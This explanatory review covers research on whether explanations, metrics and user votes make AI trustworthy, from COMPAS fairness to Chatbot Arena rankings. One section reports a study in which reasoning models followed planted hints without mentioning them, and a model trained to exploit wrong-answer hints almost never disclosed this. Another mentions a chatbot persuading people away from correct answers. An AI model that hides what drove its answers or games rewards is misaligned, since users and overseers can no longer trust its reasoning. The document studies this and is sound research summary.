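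Participants' behaviour did not match the trust they reported. The researchers counted how often participants who had disagreed with the classifier changed their answer to match it. With the 97% classifier and no highlighting, they did so in 26% of cases where the classifier was right and 6% where it was wrong. With truthful highlighting, the shares were 32% and 36%. The truthful explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing to follow the classifier, mostly when it was wrong. The figures for wrong answers are shaky, because each of the 30 or so people in a group had only one chance to be misled by a classifier this accurate, and Papenmeier and colleagues want the measure validated further. Still, the group that reported the most trust was the least likely to be misled by an error, which is a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire alone.

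Explanations can also change what people believe about a model's accuracy. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues' *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), participants reviewed 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs with 95% or 70% accuracy. As explanations, some saw boxes around distinguishing features such as ears and snouts. Others saw boxes around trees or nondescript patches of fur, and they underestimated the system's accuracy.

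That was a mistake as a judgement of what they had just seen, but it might not have been one as a forecast. A system that recognises dogs by the trees behind them will probably do worse on photographs taken indoors, and the students who lost faith in the husky classifier reasoned the same way. Whether an odd explanation should lower someone's opinion of a model depends on whether the new cases will resemble the old ones.

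### Transparent models and unusual flats

Some models are simple enough that users can see exactly how they work without a separate explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether this helps. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only the price it produced. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and a further amount for every square foot. Both groups saw the same flats and the same model prices, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from seeing the formula.

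In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula were much better at guessing what price the model would give. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, although doing so would have helped them because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last flat tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked out why, because it added $350,000 for a third bathroom no matter how small the flat was. Yet they stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not see a formula. Those with the simple formula priced the flat at $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

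In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own price for every flat before they met the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the flat itself. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing half the participants a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again did worse at correcting the model. With the message, they did as well as the others, and everyone corrected the model more.

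The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed the problem with the bathrooms at once. Still, the result casts some doubt on the argument that explanations help because they are true. The formula was the model itself, so no explanation could be more accurate, but a remark about the flat, not the formula, helped people catch the error. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, highlighted words also did less than a plain accuracy figure to help people follow the model when they should.

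### Telling people about a model's limits

Designers can't write a warning for every unusual case in advance, but software can automatically check whether a case resembles the training data. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), describes a system that does this for skin cancer. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) For each photograph of a mole or other mark, the system shows a score for the likelihood of melanoma, another for how closely the image resembles the training data, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction.

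All 418 British participants saw these three items for 15 cases, but the introduction differed between groups. One group saw no examples beforehand. Others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output, even though the skin was the same. For every case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. Ventura and colleagues wanted to know which group's trust was best calibrated, meaning that its ratings came closest to the model's real performance.

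The kind of example made no difference to trust. The group that learned about distorted photographs gave different ratings from the group without examples, but the effect was small and appeared only on some measures. On a general trust questionnaire at the end, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's prior attitudes. Ratings also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never learned which predictions were correct. The psychology students who talked to a chatbot without feedback did not learn from its errors either.

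Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases participants saw mattered far more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the model's performance, and the introduction explained about 3%. But the model's performance differed between the sets, so this distance would have varied even if every participant had rated every prediction 70. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction about 5%, which suggests that participants noticed little of either.

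A general warning given beforehand therefore seems to have less effect than a specific one given at the right moment, like the message about the bathrooms. However, the two studies differ too much to compare directly, and because everyone in the skin study saw the familiarity score, that study cannot show whether the score helped.

### Faithful and persuasive explanations

In *Interpretability evaluation*, a guide from the University of York, Ward points out that an explanation must meet two separate requirements. Stakeholders must find it suitable and satisfying, and it must be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model works. Asking users whether an explanation is convincing checks only the first requirement.

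In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to build explanations that would pass the first test and fail the second. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates.

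Next they wrote three sets of simple rules to explain this model. All three matched the model's output for 97% to 99% of defendants in the held-out data. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
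| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but they were evidently misled anyway.

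A misleading explanation can match a model's outputs because facts about people are often correlated. Suppose that two features always have the same value. If a model uses only one of them and an explanation mentions only the other, the two will agree on every case, although the explanation is wrong about what the model uses. The match is looser in real data, but a postcode and a few other details can stand in for race well enough. Developers often measure the quality of an explanation by its fidelity, the share of cases where its output matches the model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be completely misleading.

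A better check is to change only one fact in the input. If changing only the recorded race changes the model's output, the model uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani recommend research on causal explanations for this reason. They also let six more students query the model in several ways, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted it.

Even a faithful explanation may not address a stakeholder's concern. The third set of rules didn't mention race but matched the model on 98% of defendants, so a court that used those rules instead would treat nearly every defendant as the model does. Someone who objects to the use of race itself would prefer the rules, but someone who worries that Black defendants will wait in jail more often would have little reason to. That person would learn more from a table of each group's false positives than from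 any list of features.

### The reasoning that language models write

The explanation for a language model's answer often comes from the model itself. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it reads like a person thinking aloud. This reasoning is more text from the same model and may leave out what determined the answer, even though a user may take it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

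Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2%.

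The hint plays the same role as the snow in the wolf photographs, but LIME revealed the snow, whereas the written reasoning usually left out the hint. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The questions were also easy enough for a model to use a hint without writing out any steps. On harder tasks a model may need to write out its steps, so the text should reveal more. A suspicious step in the reasoning is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding none does little to rule one out.

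An explanation can persuade people even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The chatbot that talked psychology students out of correct answers was arguing for answers the researchers had assigned, so its arguments were not the reasons for those answers.

### What two citizens' juries decided

Some of the most accurate models are also the hardest to explain, so a hospital or a court may have to choose between accuracy and explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, that considered this choice. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear experts, question them and discuss a matter of policy before voting. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, and sat for five days.

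The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision that depended on the risk of reoffending. For each use, they could choose a system that was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully, one that was equally accurate and explained them partially, or one that was more accurate but gave no explanation. The table shows how all 36 jurors voted.

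| | Stroke | Kidney | Hiring | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, least accurate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The medical votes were almost the same in both cities. On hiring, Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one.

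The jurors' reasons explain much of the difference between medicine and the other cases. A correct diagnosis or a well-matched kidney benefits the patient whether or not they know how the system arrived at it. One group of jurors compared the kidney decision to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors also noted that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors made the diagnosis, and they expected a doctor to tell patients the kidney decision and answer questions.

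A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, jurors thought that reasons could help an offender to reform and could open a conversation between the offender and the authorities. They wanted explanations largely for what people could do with them afterwards. None of the experiments on trust measured this use, and an explanation could be worth having for it even if it didn't help anyone spot a wrong prediction.

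Jurors also had less faith in accuracy outside medicine. They did not believe that there was always one best person for a job, and if there isn't, it is unclear what an accurate hiring system would be accurate about. One juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in the criminal justice scenario "because the data [are] so subjective anyway", which is a problem of construct validity. Several jurors thought that explanations would let people find and challenge bias in the data, though others hoped that an automated system would be less biased than the officials it replaced.

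The choice of witnesses may explain part of the contrast. In the medical scenarios, the juries heard from witnesses who included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, the witnesses were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be subject to it. Testimony from a rejected job applicant or a former prisoner might have moved the votes in either direction. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* bases its general conclusion on an experiment in which participants used a slider to set the balance between the two for five uses of AI.

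Physicians may see the medical cases differently, partly because they have to answer for decisions in a way that patients do not. In a survey cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but they were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for it.

People do not always have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Ward quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls it a myth that the two must conflict, and van der Veer and colleagues agree that a simple model sometimes does as well as a complex one. Where the two do conflict, they advise against a law entitling everyone to an explanation of every automated decision, because it could force hospitals to use less accurate systems than patients want. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation, but only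 three voted to give up any accuracy for one.

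## Do stakeholders agree on what makes a model trustworthy?

The jurors who split three ways over hiring were all members of the public. The people who build, use or are affected by a model differ more widely in what they know and what they need from it.

### Knowledge, situation and goals

Researchers usually sort stakeholders by role, such as developer or end user, or by expertise, from novice to expert. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that both schemes group very different people together. A doctor and a patient are both end users of a diagnostic system, but the doctor decides what treatment to recommend and the patient decides whether to accept it. A scale from novice to expert also leaves out what people have learned from their own lives.

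Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge by its type and context. The type can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). The context can be machine learning, the subject that the data describe, or the wider physical and social setting, which they call the milieu. With a bank's lending model, for example, an engineer may know the mathematics of training, which is formal knowledge of machine learning. A loan officer may know how to work with the bank's older scoring software, which is instrumental knowledge of lending. An applicant may come from a district where banks long refused to lend, and so have personal knowledge of the milieu that the other two lack.

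The framework treats needs separately from knowledge and divides them into three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives:

- correcting or improving the model
- checking that it complies with rules
- deciding what to do with its output
- justifying that decision to others
- finding out how it uses one's data
- learning about the subject
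- contesting a decision

The bottom level consists of specific tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. A doctor might check a prediction's reliability before acting on it, and a patient's lawyer might do so to challenge what the doctor did.

Suresh and colleagues developed their framework for explanations, but it also works for metrics. A doctor deciding what to do about a positive result needs the model's precision. A regulator checking for discrimination needs error rates for each group. An applicant contesting a refusal needs evidence about their own case, which no metric provides. The framework is based on published research, not a survey of stakeholders, so it lists needs that people may have but doesn't show how common or strong those needs are.

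### Missed cases and false alarms

Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, measured one such need, the balance that users want between precision and recall. They described imaginary systems, such as a burglar alarm that recognises the members of a household, to 50 people. For each system, participants read up to 16 scenarios with different levels of precision and recall, expressed as counts, and rated how acceptable they found the accuracy. In one scenario, an electricity monitor correctly reported eight of ten uses of a clothes dryer and twice reported the dryer when another appliance was running.

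The researchers looked for the formula that best predicted these ratings. The most likely candidate was

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α),

where α runs from 0, if users care only about recall, to 1, if they care only about precision. At 0.5 the two count equally. A second survey, of 22 people, asked about rain forecasts.

The table gives the estimated weights. The last two columns apply them to the screening models from the earlier example, as if those models detected burglars or rain. Model A has 60% precision and 60% recall, and model B has 37.5% precision and 90% recall.

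| Application | Weight on precision (α) | Score of model A | Score of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm that texts the owner | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Rain forecast | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Electricity monitor | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| App that locates colleagues | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Burglar alarm that calls the police | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Model B would better suit users of the alarm that sends a text, and model A would better suit users of the alarm that calls the police. The two alarms do the same job and could use the same classifier. They differ only in how they respond to a detection, and a false alarm is worse when it brings the police. Some apparent disagreement about models may therefore be disagreement about consequences, which a designer can change without changing the model.

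People showed a clear preference for recall only for the alarm that sends a text. The other weights are compatible with 0.5, which would mean no preference, although 88% of the people in the rain survey said that unexpected rain was worse than an unnecessary umbrella. The estimate for the text alarm was also unstable, at 0.30 in one half of the sample and 0.42 in the other.

People may be stricter about accuracy in a survey than in everyday use. Participants in the rain survey also rated forecasting services they used, and were more lenient towards these than towards imaginary services with the same accuracy. Kay and colleagues predicted the ratings of real services to within 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, but always guessing the middle rating would have come within 1.09.

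Each weight describes a whole group. The analysis allowed some people to be harder to please than others, but it assumed that everyone wanted the same balance of precision and recall in a given application, so it could not have detected a minority who wanted the opposite balance.

### Twenty choices between job-matching models

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, estimated separate weights for each person. They asked 837 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine a website that predicts which job applicants an employer will hire. Participants saw a table of ten applicants that listed each one's race (Black or White), expertise (high or low), actual result, and predictions from two invented models. They picked the model they thought was better, and did this for 20 different pairs.

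Yokota and Nakao described each model by seven metrics. Four were accuracy, precision, recall and specificity. The other three concerned fairness:

- disparate impact = share of Black applicants predicted to be hired / the same share for White applicants
- equal opportunity = recall among Black applicants / recall among White applicants
- counterfactual fairness = highly qualified applicants predicted to be hired / all applicants

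(The last term usually means that a prediction would have stayed the same had the applicant been of another race.)

The researchers assumed that each person gives every metric a weight and that a model's utility, meaning its value to that person, is the sum of the weighted metrics. If the two models have utilities V₁ and V₂, the chance of choosing the first is

exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)).

A computer then finds the weights that make the person's 20 choices most likely.

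Suppose five of the ten applicants were hired. Model 1 predicts that these five and one other were hired, so its precision is 83% and its recall 100%. Model 2 misses one of the five and makes no other mistake, so its precision is 100% and its recall 80%. Someone who gives precision a weight of 6, recall a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 0 would value model 1 at 7.0 and model 2 at 7.6, and would choose model 2 about 65% of the time.

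The last step was to group people with similar weights, which gave five clusters.

| Cluster | People | High weight | Low weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity | Precision |
| B | 368 | Precision | Specificity |
| C | 41 | Equal opportunity, counterfactual fairness | Disparate impact |
| D | 29 | None clearly | Equal opportunity, counterfactual fairness, accuracy, specificity, recall |
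| E | 22 | Disparate impact, specificity | Equal opportunity, recall |

(One passage in the paper's discussion swaps the descriptions of A and B.) The two large clusters contain 89% of the participants, who showed no particular interest in the fairness metrics. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging everyone's preferences could hide those of the other 11%. They also looked for traits the members of each cluster shared. People in cluster C tended to have programmed for more years, and 14 of the 22 people in cluster E had high incomes, compared with a third of the whole sample. Gender and political party made no notable difference.

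The difference between clusters A and B may not be real. The two models in each pair differed on only two applicants and were both right about the other eight, so the model with better specificity always had better precision too. In the example, model 2 is better on both because it has no false positives. Twenty such choices can hardly distinguish a preference for precision from a preference for specificity, and Yokota and Nakao themselves observe that people in both clusters seem to want fewer false positives.

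The method may also have missed an interest in fairness. A disparate impact of 1 means the model favours neither race, so someone who wants equal treatment would prefer 1 to both 0.8 and 1.25. But a weighted sum can only represent a preference for higher or lower values, so this person could end up with a weight near zero and seem indifferent to fairness.

The participants were also not typical of people who look for work through a website. All of them had jobs, and 94.8% said they had built a machine learning model. Only 3.1%, or about 26 people, were African American, although two of the three fairness metrics compare Black applicants with White ones.

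### The COMPAS dispute

A real disagreement of this kind arose over COMPAS, a program used in American courts to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years, and concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied in *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion.

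The two sides had used the same data. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes ProPublica's analysis. The table shows the main results, counting a medium or high score as a flag. The reoffending rates come from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017).

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged defendants who reoffended (precision) | 63% | 59% |
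| Defendants who did not reoffend but were flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders who were not flagged (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| All defendants who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

Northpointe cited the first row, which shows that a flag means roughly the same thing for both groups, so a judge who sees one has no reason to consider the defendant's race. ProPublica cited the second and third rows, which show that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be flagged, and that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to go unflagged.

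Both sides calculated correctly, and no better calculation could have satisfied them both. A hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 defendants shows why. In each group, 70% of the people the model flags reoffend, and the model misses 30% of reoffenders. However, 50% of the first group reoffends, compared with 25% of the second.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
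| Reoffenders flagged (70%) | 350 | 175 |
| Everyone flagged (so that 70% are reoffenders) | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 150 | 75 |
| Did not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

Nothing in the calculation refers to race or to any fault in the model. Group 1 has more reoffenders, so the model must flag more people to catch the same share of them. If the same share of those flags are mistaken, there are more mistakes, and they fall on fewer people. Chouldechova gives the general formula,

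FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the base rate, PPV the precision, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The real figures from Broward County give false positive rates of 44% and 23%, very close to what ProPublica found.

If two groups have different base rates and a model has the same precision for both, then its false positive rates, its false negative rates or both must differ between the groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose the court insisted on a false positive rate of 10% for both imaginary groups and kept the share of missed reoffenders at 30%. The model could then wrongly flag only 50 people in group 1, and its precision there would have to rise to 87.5%. A flag would become much stronger evidence against someone in group 1 than against someone in group 2. If precision stayed at 70% instead, the model would have to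 miss 77% of the reoffenders in group 1.

The metric a person prefers depends on their role. ProPublica pointed out in its reply to Northpointe that the program's customers are mainly judges, and that things look "very different" to defendants, especially those wrongly classified as future criminals. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, which precision measures. Defendants who intend to stay out of trouble want to know how likely they are to be flagged anyway, which the false positive rate measures. In Suresh and colleagues' terms, the judge needs to act on the output and the defendant may need to contest it.

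How much a difference in false positive rates matters also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and all others get the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the two groups is then the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. With penalties of one and three years and the rates from Broward County, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about five months longer on average than their white counterparts. If flagged people are instead offered a place in a support programme, those wrongly flagged may benefit. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the formula supports this, because it determines which combinations are possible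 but not which is best.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the two-year data set had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica relied on, but the lower base rate reduces precision, meaning that fewer flagged people reoffended than either side believed. Even the corrected data include only offences that came to the authorities' attention. If the police watch one group more closely, some of the difference in base rates comes from the policing.

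Yokota and Nakao cite an experiment by Harrison and colleagues in which members of the public regarded a model of this kind as biased when its false positive rates put African American defendants at a disadvantage. They also cite research in which people prioritised accuracy over fairness more strongly for a model that detects cancer than for one that predicts how severe flu symptoms will be.

### Colleagues, companies and certifiers

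Stakeholders, even computer scientists, also judge models by things that no metric covers. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight researchers, six of them students, about leaderboards that rank language models. Seven said they mainly choose models on the recommendation of people they know, and one put the share at 90%. They trusted colleagues more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the companies that sell the models. Seven knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. All eight preferred leaderboards based on people's votes.

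Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but still used them to roughly narrow their search for a model. They call this a paradox, but using a distrusted source isn't very paradoxical if the alternative is to try dozens of models. The claim is also somewhat at odds with their finding that five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The interviewers showed everyone examples, so some may have formed their opinions during the interview.

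The researchers' needs differed by field. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the highest-scoring models, while those who studied how people use computers felt no such pressure. One participant did not understand "what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%". Seven wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs, and five wanted separate scores for separate tasks. There were only eight participants, all connected to one Canadian university, so their answers can't establish how common these views are. Metrics may still have mattered even though participants relied on colleagues, since those colleagues may have consulted a leaderboard themselves.

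In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had received decisions made with AI, five of them about job applications. Both groups said that performance and errors matter, but they attached even more importance to other people, including the team that built the system, its other users, and whoever uses it to make the decision. Most thought an official certificate would increase trust, though several said this would depend on who issued it. One participant said trustworthiness is less about AI than about the relation "between the individual and the entity or the organization" behind the system.

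The two groups disagreed about what would help. Several developers wanted to be open about how they had prepared the data and built the system, which none of the people subject to decisions mentioned. Some developers also believed in explaining individual recommendations, but one person subject to decisions said that anybody with time to study the explanations would have made the decision themselves. Both groups wanted interactive systems, but the developers wanted users to be able to explore a recommendation, while the people subject to decisions wanted to be able to argue with it. One of them described being "filtered out", and another wanted to be able to say, "Hey, but look at this and that".

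These findings rest on what fourteen people said about their own trust, and nobody measured whether a certificate or a well-liked company would have changed it. The job applicants presumably never saw an accuracy figure for the system that assessed them, which may explain why they talked about people. The developers had not built the systems that assessed these applicants, so the two groups had different products in mind.

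Standards can vary as much within a group as between groups. *Trustworthy enough?* (Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues) draws on interviews with 65 people about a "virtual doctor" based on a language model. Their trust ranged from none to complete, and many said it depended on certain conditions. The reasons for this variation included differences in personal standards and in ideas of how the system worked, and whether outside parties had helped to develop and test it.

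Balloli, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *Where is this coming from?*, found similar variety among people who need or give advice about pregnancy and childbirth. They held four group discussions in Michigan with 24 people: 11 who were pregnant or had recently given birth, five clinicians, and eight health workers such as doulas, who support women through birth. The participants saw a mock-up of an AI tool that uses documents checked by clinicians to answer questions, and declines to answer if it has no relevant document.

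The pregnant women and new mothers disagreed about what makes information credible. One trusted her provider to follow the latest research, though she also used Reddit for obscure questions. Another said that hospitals take a very long time to adopt new evidence, and worried about a tool that contradicts a doctor who is "still old school". A clinician's approval of an answer would be a good reason for the first woman to believe it, but might be a weaker one for the second. Many also wanted stories from people like themselves, but providing these would not improve a tool's score on a test of factual accuracy.

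Participants agreed more about what the tool should disclose. Participants in every group asked who had checked an answer, when, and what would happen if it was wrong. They wanted a way to report errors, and strict, simple rules about who could see their questions, because some feared that asking about certain subjects could get them reported to child protective services. Balloli and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted", and suggest attaching the reviewer's role and the date of the last review to every answer. The participants had only seen pictures of the tool, so the discussions do not show whether people would look at these details when they had an urgent question.

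## Do users' votes and ratings measure trustworthiness?

Fixed tests leave out much of what stakeholders care about. Some leaderboards instead let users judge models' answers themselves, and all eight researchers in the Canadian interviews preferred these. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now belongs to a company called Arena.

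*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any question and see answers from two unnamed language models side by side. Visitors vote for one answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad, and only then learn which models wrote the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get a large and varied public to score answers consistently.

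### From votes to a ranking

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that scores competitors from the results of paired contests. If models A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Arena then publishes them on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings. For ratings R(A) and R(B) on that scale, the formula becomes

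P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is about 0.56, so the chance that a voter prefers A is 1/1.56, or about 64%. Voters would still prefer B in about 36 of every 100 comparisons.

The method can also compare models that users have never compared directly. If A wins 64% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 64% of its comparisons with C, then A is rated 200 points above C and is expected to win 76% of their comparisons. These predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them. A rating therefore shows how a model compares with the others on the site, but not whether it is good enough for a given purpose.

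The formula also represents each model with a single number, even though the gap between two models can vary by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on several topics, using 30 questions per topic and another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. GPT-4's overall lead therefore depends on what visitors ask.

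### What voters notice

Votes can reflect qualities that no answer key covers, such as whether a travel plan is useful, a joke is funny or a reply has the right tone. Users also ask new questions, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But voters usually can't tell whether an answer is true unless they know the subject or look it up.

To test the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers after checking the facts. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

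This agreement, which they consider high, is weaker evidence than it looks. The students preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 83% to 89% of comparisons, so somebody who always voted for it without reading either answer would probably have agreed with the students at least as often as the real voters did. The votes put the models in the right order but understated the difference between them. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, a lead of about 250 Elo points, while the students preferred it 87% to 89% of the time, a lead of 330 to 370 points.

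Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study assesses helpfulness and overlooks safety. They also expect the site's visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from the ones people ask at work. Visitors usually vote within minutes. Someone having a diabetic emergency who is told they can wait a day or two to seek care might find the answer clear and reassuring, and would vote before finding out that it was wrong.

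### Rising standards

The "both are bad" button is the only part of the vote where users judge whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to study whether people's standards change. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

Voters became harder to satisfy over time without changing their minds about which model was better. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it increased in every pair. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

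The share also rose among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so a change in who votes does not explain the rise. The researchers identified voters by network address, which does not always correspond to one person. Harder questions might explain some of the rise. The researchers controlled for the language, length and difficulty of the questions, but the data did not include the questions themselves.

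A company that watches its satisfaction ratings could therefore conclude that a model has got worse when only its users' expectations have changed. Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge a few fixed models at the same time and using the change in those ratings to correct the others. In their test, this reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also point out that voters may have become better at noticing flaws. In that case, the later ratings would be more accurate, and correcting them would make them comparable with the earlier ratings but no closer to the truth.

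### The Leaderboard Illusion

Comparisons are steadier than ratings, but companies can still influence them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records of two million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to Arena's private testing, which let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see the ratings, and publish only the version they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and none from university laboratories.

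Every rating contains some random error, so the best of several ratings is likely to be too high. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model, and each rating has a margin of error of 20 points either way. The best of ten ratings would on average be about 16 points above the model's true level, and the best of 27 about 20 points above. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

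Arena replied that the two ratings' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose the higher rating benefits from noise. Arena's stronger argument is that new votes after the release gradually reduce this advantage to zero. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

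The audit's own estimate is less reliable. It comes from a simulation, and the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

The two sides also disputed how much of the data open models receive. Arena said the audit put their share at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The audit separately lists models that people can download but whose makers do not publish everything else, at 29.7%. Together the two groups received 38.5%, which is close to Arena's figure. Google alone received an estimated 19.2%, and OpenAI 20.4%.

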